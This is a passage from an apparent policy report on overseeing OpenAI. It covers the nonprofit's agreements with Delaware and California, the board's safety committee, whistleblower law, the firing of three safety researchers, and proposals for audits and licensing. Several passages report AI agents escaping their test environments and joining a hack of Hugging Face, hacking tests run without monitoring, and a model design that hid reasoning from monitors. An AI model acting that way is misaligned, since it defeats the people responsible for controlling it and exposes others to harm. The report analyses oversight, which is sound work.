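The states also wanted more separation between the two boards. Delaware's version requires at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the for-profit board within a year. California's version calls for the chair and "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, an existing director had to leave the for-profit board, and appointing a newcomer would not have been enough.

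The nonprofit got surprisingly favourable terms on resources. The for-profit company must give it, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides.

The for-profit company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't provide for separate meetings between the state and the SSC, the committee responsible for safety, so the attorney general's office might never hear from the SSC unless it asks to.

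Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order compliance, or argue that OpenAI had broken the conditions on which the state agreed not to object.

### How the first year went

Campaign groups have made most of the public assessments of OpenAI's compliance, and they tend to interpret doubtful evidence against the company. One such group, Not For Private Gain, reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumably compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three, and left the other four as partial or undecided. The group is a determined critic of OpenAI, yet it found no clear breach. But "presumably compliant" often meant only that nobody outside the company had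 evidence either way.

The agreements are strongest on the second of the four questions about boards, whether the directors had legal authority. Few AI companies have a safety body with as much power on paper as the SSC.

It is much less clear whether the SSC has accurate information. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sees the safety information that the for-profit board receives, but nobody has shown that the warnings before the Hugging Face attack reached either board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Part-time directors without their own staff have to rely on the people they oversee to tell them what to worry about.

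Thin staffing is also evidence on the third question, whether the board is willing to act, because the nonprofit's directors ultimately decide what resources it needs. If the SSC lacks investigators, the simplest explanation is that the board has not insisted on them. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was asked about research staff, so his answer may not fairly represent his view of how OpenAI should be governed. Still, a chair who saw overseeing safety as the nonprofit's main job would probably have mentioned it.

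The best evidence that the SSC is willing to intervene is Kolter's testimony, on 12 May 2026, that it had twice formally requested a delay. This answers a criticism from the previous autumn, when Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

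However, the SSC had held its oversight powers since September 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the agreements with the states. A delay that came before the agreements would show that the committee can act, but not that the attorneys general made it more likely to act. Neither delay helps answer the fourth question, whether a decision holds under pressure, because the committee had not faced any.

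### Two directors out of eleven

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to sit only on its board. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on aligning language models and later worked on AI safety for the US government. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's one-year assessment published in October, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, made during an uproar over the company's safety practices.

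Adding Christiano clearly satisfied Delaware's version of the rule. Under the stricter reading of California's, OpenAI still had to move an existing director off the for-profit board, though Bonta's office may well have meant only that two directors should be independent of that board by the deadline. Moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards from nine to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine.

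Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors therefore also owe duties to the for-profit company. A majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to win a vote. They need allies less when the SSC can act alone, but the full board defines the committee's powers. Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote, because a director who understands how models can evade monitoring is better placed to notice what is missing from an executive's briefing.

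*OpenAI Report Card* also alleges a pattern of self-dealing. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

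These interests do not prove that anyone compromised on safety, and people with experience running large companies will often have business ties to OpenAI. How much an interest matters depends on the decision. A shareholder in a chip supplier gains when OpenAI trains more and larger models, and so has a reason to dislike a pause. The chief executive of an OpenAI customer probably cares less about one delayed launch. The memorandum requires most of the for-profit's directors to be independent, but lets the for-profit's board judge whether a relationship could affect a member's independence.

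The same campaign group says OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. But when directors decide on safety, the agreement with California ties them to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. A shorter statement elsewhere doesn't breach the agreement, though it may reflect the company's priorities.

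The annual report should be one of the easiest commitments to check. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September 2026. The natural deadline was 28 October, a year after the restructuring, though OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gave it until the end of 2026. Anyone assessing compliance should check the publication date first, then what the report contains about the SSC. A report that described the Foundation's grants but left out the SSC might meet the commitment's wording without helping anyone judge whether the nonprofit was overseeing the company.

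### Delaware's subpoena

By autumn 2026 both states were demanding records. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department had served an investigative subpoena on the company. The subpoena doesn't mean the state has found a violation, but it came from the office that had approved the restructuring a year earlier, partly because of promises about safety.

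California had served its own subpoena by early October, and an inquiry of some kind was already open before the attack became widely known. Bracy, who belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, wrote on 22 July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to a public records request. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, dates the investigation of the attack to September, so the earlier inquiry may have been about something else. California sued in November under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which do not require a court to judge how the nonprofit's directors behaved.

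Delaware may be better placed to ask that question, because its law defines the directors' duties. Besides the SSC's papers from before the attack, the most useful records would be the contract that sets out its approval right, which would show what the committee could have done, and any requests it made for staff, which would show whether it had tried to prepare. If the company refused such requests, the fault would lie mainly with the company, but if the committee never made any, that would be evidence against the directors.

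### Companies with no charity in control

Most leading developers are outside the reach of this remedy.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Could a charity regulator intervene in the board? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Yes |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority and stockholders the rest | Probably not; the company and long-standing stockholders enforce the trustees' duties |
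| Google | Stockholders of its parent, Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | No |
| Meta | Stockholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | No |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | No |

xAI's place in the table is recent, since it merged with SpaceX only shortly before the trial ended, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Anthropic is the closest case to OpenAI because its trustees also serve a public purpose. But no charity owns the company, and an attorney general who disliked how the trustees behaved would have to find some other legal basis for a suit.

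OpenAI faces demands from two attorneys general because its founders made it a charity, while Meta, whose founder answers to nobody on such matters, faces none. A founder starting an AI company today could reasonably conclude that charitable control brings years of litigation and little commercial benefit. Enforcement by charity regulators may therefore be most useful for holding OpenAI to a choice it has already made, and it is unlikely to spread to other companies without a law that requires it.

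### After a share offering

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI had filed for a share offering by June 2026. The nonprofit should legally keep its control after an offering, because that control rests on a special class of stock, Class N. Bracy points out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the directors.

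California's memorandum gives this arrangement some protection. The nonprofit must approve most new kinds of stock that would carry a vote on directors, and must notify the state 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The notice gives the state time to object but no veto. If the nonprofit's directors decided to give up control, Bonta would have three weeks to go to court, and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to help him prepare.

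The wording leaves at least one gap, because the memorandum says the nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word about removing them. Other stockholders might therefore have a vote on removal. Investors who removed a director would still have to accept the nonprofit's choice of successor, but the threat of removal alone might discourage a director from blocking a profitable launch.

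Financial pressure is a bigger concern than the stock's legal terms. Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. If the SSC delayed a model and the share price fell 5%, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants. Directors who also oversee its work on curing diseases would see how much money the delay had cost it. The mission rule bars them from considering stockholders' interests in a safety decision, but it is less clear that they must ignore money meant for charity.

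Disclosure in the offering documents could help a little. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain these governance risks to investors, and to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does. If investors had read that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety, they could hardly claim later that they weren't told. But OpenAI had warned its early investors too, and they still pressed for Altman's return in 2023.

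### Whether a regulator can make a board willing

A regulator is most useful when a board is poorly informed. Subpoenas can show what executives withheld, and directors who expect an official to read their minutes have a reason to ask more questions. Delaware law also allows claims against directors who made no real effort to monitor a serious danger or knowingly ignored warnings, as Boeing's stockholders alleged its directors had. At a charity, the attorney general could bring such a claim.

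The law is much harder to use against directors who studied a risk and approved it anyway. Courts ask whether directors acted loyally and with reasonable care. They rarely ask whether the decision was right. A board that read the safety reports, discussed them and voted to launch would probably win, even if a braver board would have refused. An attorney general's office also has no special ability to judge an AI model. When California reviews a major corporate transaction, it can charge the nonprofit for experts, but the clause that allows this does not cover reviews of safety decisions.

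Attorneys general also have their own interests. Both Bonta and Jennings hold elected office. The memorandum opens with praise for the jobs and the billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to California, and its first term is that the company will keep its headquarters there. Bonta listed that commitment beside those on safety and charitable assets in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). An official who is pleased to have kept a company in the state may hesitate to demand something that would make it leave, though California's lawsuit a year later suggests that the hesitation has limits.

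A regulator also could not easily have rescued the 2023 board, because no attorney general can order researchers to keep working for a company they want to leave. If the directors themselves are the problem, a court can remove them for serious misconduct, but the remaining directors would then normally choose the replacements.

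## Protecting employees who report: whistleblower law

Employees are usually the first to notice a problem at an AI company, and officials and directors can't act until they learn of it. Whistleblower law makes it illegal to punish employees for passing certain information to certain people. The law only helps information reach those people, who still need the power and the will to act on it.

Employees can tell directors what executives have kept from them, and they can alert a regulator to a broken promise when only insiders have the evidence. For example, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned risk tiers to GPT-5.6 and kept them private or never assigned them, but anyone who worked on the assessments could report the answer to California's attorney general.

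Better information would not have saved OpenAI's board in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever had already given the directors his complaints about Sam Altman, and they lost because the staff could leave. Two employees had a different problem before the Hugging Face attack. According to The New York Times, they warned of poor monitoring, but the executives they told wanted the models out on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered a congressman's questions on 31 August, according to a later letter from House Democrats that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

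Writing to directors can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about the danger of spies stealing model weights and research secrets, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure. Even if his account of the warning is accurate, California law at the time probably did not protect the memo, because weak security is not in itself illegal.

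### Who and what California protects

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees. They may report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it.

SB 53 added protections for a smaller group, which Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct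 the problem. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees for these reports or use a contract to prevent them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the law's safety rules, but an employee can sue over retaliation. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This standard is hard to meet if the company has few records of how it made the decision.

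Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update anyone who reports every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

Quarterly reports can reach directors too late. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first warning sign in May 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face. If directors receive reports every 13 weeks, and a warning is equally likely to arrive at any point in that cycle, they have a 6/13, or 46%, chance of seeing it within six weeks. A company can send urgent reports sooner, but the law doesn't require it. The law also may not require OpenAI to send reports to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs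 to the nonprofit, though most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit board and would see the reports there.

### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little to protect them because it covered illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

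SB 53 fills only part of this gap, because few dangers clearly meet its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. To be protected, an OpenAI employee who warned in June 2026 that agents were getting out of their test environment would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a danger on that scale or a violation of the law. The employee might well have had reasonable cause, since the agents were skilled hackers, but people deciding whether to risk their jobs want more certainty than that. The attack that followed fell below California's reporting threshold.

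An employee outside SB 53's smaller group, such as an engineer with no responsibility for safety, has even less protection. Section 1102.5 would cover a report that the company was violating SB 53, but not a report of a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of law.

Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, every definite promise in a framework adds to what employees can safely report. If a framework promises that the company will monitor every test of a hacking model, an unmonitored test is a suspected violation. If it promises only to consider monitoring, whether the same test violates the framework is a matter of opinion, and an employee who reports it would have to rely on the catastrophic danger rule.

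### Congress and the European Union

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to federal court, even if their contracts had an arbitration clause. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

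| | Who may report | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53 and specific catastrophic dangers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, similar employees who can investigate |
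| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law on AI, security lapses, unaddressed dangers | Federal officials, Congress, managers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Most workers, including contractors, applicants and former staff | Suspected breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Internal channels, public authorities, and in some cases the public |

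Some federal law already applies to AI companies. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud on stockholders. That could include a false statement to investors about safety tests, but not a dangerous test that the company described accurately.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The gap in protection for reporting dangerous but legal conduct is smaller in the EU because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who sees a developer ignoring a serious danger can usually report it as a suspected breach.

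The directive also sometimes protects people who go to the press, which California's laws do not. They are protected if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent. But national courts in Europe enforce these rights, so an engineer OpenAI employs and fires in San Francisco probably can't rely on them.

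### Equity in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Vox revealed the terms that month. Altman denied having known about them, and Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company this power. They were the founding documents of the entity that held the staff's equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI said it never used the power, but this is only a partial defence, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

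OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and let Kokotajlo keep his equity. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that it also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to regulators, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

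SB 53 would now prevent a similar agreement from blocking a covered employee's report to the attorney general, but it would not stop a company from paying people to keep quiet in public. By 2025, Anthropic had gone further by promising in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This commitment was voluntary, but former employees could easily check it against their own contracts.

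### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's analysis of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

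The leak inquiry began after a September news article about Astra's design, which reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that at least some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, with disappearing messages on. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs.

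OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policies involved. It says a thorough investigation found violations of clear rules on sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

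The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He did so with the knowledge of directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

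In a letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the September article. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to persuade several companies to limit designs that make models harder to monitor. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

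Their letter came out before the detailed reports about Signal and does not mention the chats. OpenAI has never explained what was wrong with Korbak's contact with METR. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine rule against people who had good reason to think it didn't apply to them.

The theory that OpenAI retaliated against the three for wanting slower AI development looks weak. They had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development, but 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for a slower pace, and the company left hundreds of them alone. It may still have wanted to make an example of the most prominent.

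### Whether any statute protected them

The main legal difficulty is that the recipients, METR, Redwood Research and other AI companies, are all private organisations. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said that existing law protects Californians who tell the government or someone inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Bullock's view that the law probably shouldn't cover such disclosures, though Bullock withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were acceptable. OpenAI's permission for Korbak to talk to METR could help show that he followed the company's rules, but it would not make METR a protected recipient.

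Balesni's conversations with directors and executives are a more promising basis for protection because they took place inside the company, but protection would also depend on what he told them. A general argument that the industry should keep its models easy to monitor is a safety judgement, and no law requires companies to agree with it. A warning that a specific model had become so hard to monitor that it posed a catastrophic danger could fall under SB 53. Such a warning would be plausible for Astra, which OpenAI itself rated "Critical" for hacking. A report that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework could also qualify.

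SB 53 would probably also have protected Korbak if he had told a manager that the events before the Hugging Face attack violated the framework. All three probably had jobs that SB 53 covers, but none of them describes making such a report in their letter. Wang did tell an executive about a problem, but the problem was her own access to the executive's email, not a danger to the public.

On the public evidence, probably no whistleblower statute protected the conduct for which OpenAI says it fired the three employees. The dispute over its reasons is therefore less important legally than it looks. California employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that isn't unlawful, so OpenAI doesn't have to prove misconduct unless one of the three can first point to a protected act that contributed to the decision. That employee would need a dated message to a manager or director about a suspected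 violation or a specific danger, and some sign that the people who made the decision knew about it. OpenAI's best evidence would be the written rule, proof that staff had received it before September, and examples of other people it had dismissed for similar conduct.

Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked for some of this evidence in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. Democrats were then the minority in the House, so they could not compel Altman to answer.

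### What the dismissals say about promises and the board

Critics see the firings as a broken promise as well as retaliation. Altman said on 12 September that giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) points out that OpenAI fired the three two days after Brockman signed.

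The timing is embarrassing, but dismissing an evaluator's contact does not break a promise to work with the evaluator, as long as someone else takes over. It would be a commitment failure if OpenAI used the dismissals to justify withholding the promised access, as the three said they feared.

The letter also affects how to judge OpenAI's board. Whatever the SSC knew before October, it now knows that three former employees allege that safety staff are afraid to speak. If its papers show that it interviewed current staff or looked at the investigators' file, it was doing its job, even if it decided that the dismissals were fair. If they contain no sign of either, the problem is the committee's unwillingness to investigate, because it depends on employees for information and has an obvious reason to check whether they still feel able to provide it.

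### Trade secrets and security

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about leaks. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where its executives met, according to Free Press Journal. Details of a model's design can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Even if a safety researcher shares them only with a trusted friend, someone could steal them from the friend's phone. If every employee could decide which outsiders deserved to know, the company could hardly keep the secrets that its safety framework requires it to protect.

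These are much stronger reasons to restrict what employees tell private groups than what they tell officials or directors. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Directors already have a right to the company's secrets. A company that punishes an employee for reporting to an official or a director, as Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did, can't easily justify the punishment as a security measure.

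Disappearing messages made the October case harder for everyone. They may have hidden a leak, but they also destroyed evidence that could have cleared the three. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages, with an exception for investigating misconduct, so OpenAI's requests to see their phones may well have been legal. Those requests could still discourage other staff from contacting anyone outside the company, even with permission.

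That discouragement matters most when few people know about a problem, and many of the most sensitive decisions at an AI company involve only a handful of people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each employee who notices a danger has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If ten people notice, the chance that at least one reports is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 65%. If only two people notice, the same fear nearly halves the chance of a report, from 36% to 19%.

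The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules could specify which subjects a METR contact may discuss, which messaging apps are acceptable, and who can approve an exception. They would protect trade secrets at least as well as an unclear policy and make any later dismissal easier to judge. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told staff in a memo that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI could easily demonstrate that agreement by publishing the rules.

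## Outside checks and permission: audits and licensing

Whistleblower law depends on an employee who notices a problem and is willing to risk reporting it. An auditor looks for problems whether or not anyone has complained. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get a public body's permission before it trains or releases a model. American developers need no such permission today, and they mostly choose their own outside reviewers and decide what those reviewers see.

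### Three kinds of audit

An auditor can check whether an AI company followed its safety policy (a compliance audit), whether the policy is good enough (an adequacy audit), or whether the board receives accurate information and can act on it (a board audit). A company can pass one of these and fail the others.

A compliance audit tests for a commitment failure by comparing the company's promises with its conduct. An outside critic can make the same comparison, but the auditor can also read the company's logs. In an adequacy audit, the auditor compares the policy with an external standard. In a board audit, the auditor compares what the directors heard with what employees knew, and finds out what the directors could have done about it.

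Only a board audit directly addresses board failure. A company might keep every promise and have excellent safeguards while its directors know almost nothing about either. Their ignorance would start to matter when a danger came up that the policy didn't cover and the executives preferred to ignore.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. It recommends that auditors verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, so they would include part of a board audit. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, which could gain from more auditing. These contributors are also among the few people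 who know how such assessments work in practice.

### Access, independence and payment

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditing in general, but the three kinds of audit need somewhat different ones.

| Audit | Access | Independence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Test logs, security records, and the policy in force on each date | The auditor sells the company no other services and chooses which records to examine | The company can pay, on standard terms, if it can't drop an auditor over a bad result |
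| Adequacy | The same records, plus the models and the research behind the safeguards | Someone other than the company writes the standard, and the auditor has not recently worked for the company or a rival | A levy on all developers, which a public body spends |
| Board | Minutes, board papers, internal messages, and private interviews with directors and staff | The auditor answers to the directors or a regulator, and executives have no say in the choice | A budget that executives can't cut |

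Auditors are more likely to find failures when they have access to all of a company's logs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 hacking tests in a year and fails to monitor three of them. An auditor who picks 50 tests at random has about a 14% chance of including any of the three. If the auditor can instead run a program over all 1,000 logs, it will find all three, provided the logs are complete.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. That access would probably show whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research. To protect secrets, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. AI tools could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share.

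An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. Congress then set up a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also call for cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

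An auditor's dependence on its client does the most harm in an adequacy audit, because whether a safeguard is good enough is a matter of judgement, and small concessions to the client are hard to detect. In a board audit, the main danger is that the people being audited choose the auditor. Executives should not choose the auditor, who may have to find out whether they misled the directors. The directors also have a conflict of interest, because the auditor may find that they ignored a warning. At OpenAI, the directors who commissioned WilmerHale's review of the 2023 crisis also had an interest in its result.

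### The reviews developers accept now

Developers already let outsiders examine some of their models and reports. According to Brundage and colleagues, these reviews usually take place under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can strongly influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewers publish. OpenAI, for example, limited METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack.

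Anthropic has given up more control on paper. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. But the review assesses the company's estimate of its risks and need not cover what the board knew.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A clean audit today is therefore better evidence that an honest company has avoided mistakes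 than that a company hasn't deceived its auditors.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews combined with automated monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents. An annual audit of OpenAI that ended in April 2026 would have missed the warnings in May, June and July. If every containment failure had triggered a review, auditors could have been at work by 5 July, provided the staff who saw the failure recognised it and told them.

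### How weak promises pass

Imagine two companies that each run 100 hacking tests.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | "We will monitor every hacking test" | "We may monitor hacking tests where appropriate" |
| Conduct | Monitored 98 tests | Monitored none |
| Compliance audit | Fail | Pass |
| Adequacy audit | Probably a pass, with two errors to fix | Fail |

Company B is more dangerous, but it gets the better compliance result and can advertise it. If customers and officials reward clean compliance audits, Company A's lawyers will recommend Company B's wording.

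This could easily have happened at OpenAI, whose published commitments let it run its hacking tests in 2026 without monitoring. An auditor checking only for compliance could have seen in June that the monitors were off and still had no violation to report for it.

Adequacy audits avoid this problem, but they need a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Under the blueprint, a government testing body would develop these methods later with the companies it would test. Officials need the companies' knowledge, but a standard written this way may end up describing what the companies already do.

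### What a board audit could find

A board audit could show fairly well whether directors had accurate information and legal authority, because the auditor could read records that companies keep private. At OpenAI, these records include the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right.

Willingness is harder to judge, and no document can show in advance whether a decision would be carried out and not reversed. A company could run a drill in which the committee orders a halt to a training run and the auditor times how long staff take to comply. The drill would expose unclear instructions and missing permissions, but it wouldn't show how investors would react to a real halt.

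An auditor at OpenAI in October 2023 would probably have reported that the directors had full legal authority but poor information. The report might have helped the directors by giving them independent evidence to show the staff when they dismissed Altman, but it wouldn't have stopped Microsoft from offering every employee a job.

Audits of other subjects can also help a board. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive the full, unredacted reports, even when the public gets only a summary. Directors would then have a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

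### How a licence would work

An auditor can only report a problem, and someone else has to act on the report. A licensing authority can act on it directly. In May 2023 Altman himself suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take the licence away. China already makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, though its checks are mostly about content. A licence for frontier models would involve six steps:

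1. **Threshold.** The law says which models need a licence, according to the computing power used in training, the cost, or what the model can do.
2. **Application.** Before training, the developer describes the planned model, its security, the tests it will run and how it would stop the training. It applies again before release.
3. **Evidence.** The developer supplies test results and audit reports, and lets the agency's own experts test the model. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against it.
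4. **Decision.** The agency approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as monitoring during every test. The developer can appeal to a court.
5. **Monitoring.** The developer reports incidents, accepts inspections and applies again if the model changes substantially.
6. **Revocation.** If the developer breaks the conditions or new dangers appear, the agency suspends or withdraws the licence, and the developer has to stop training or take the model off the market.

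Revoking a license has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. For those models, the licensing decision before release matters most.

Training and release need separate permission, because a licence that covered only releases would not have applied to the unreleased research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Rivals, boards and the truth

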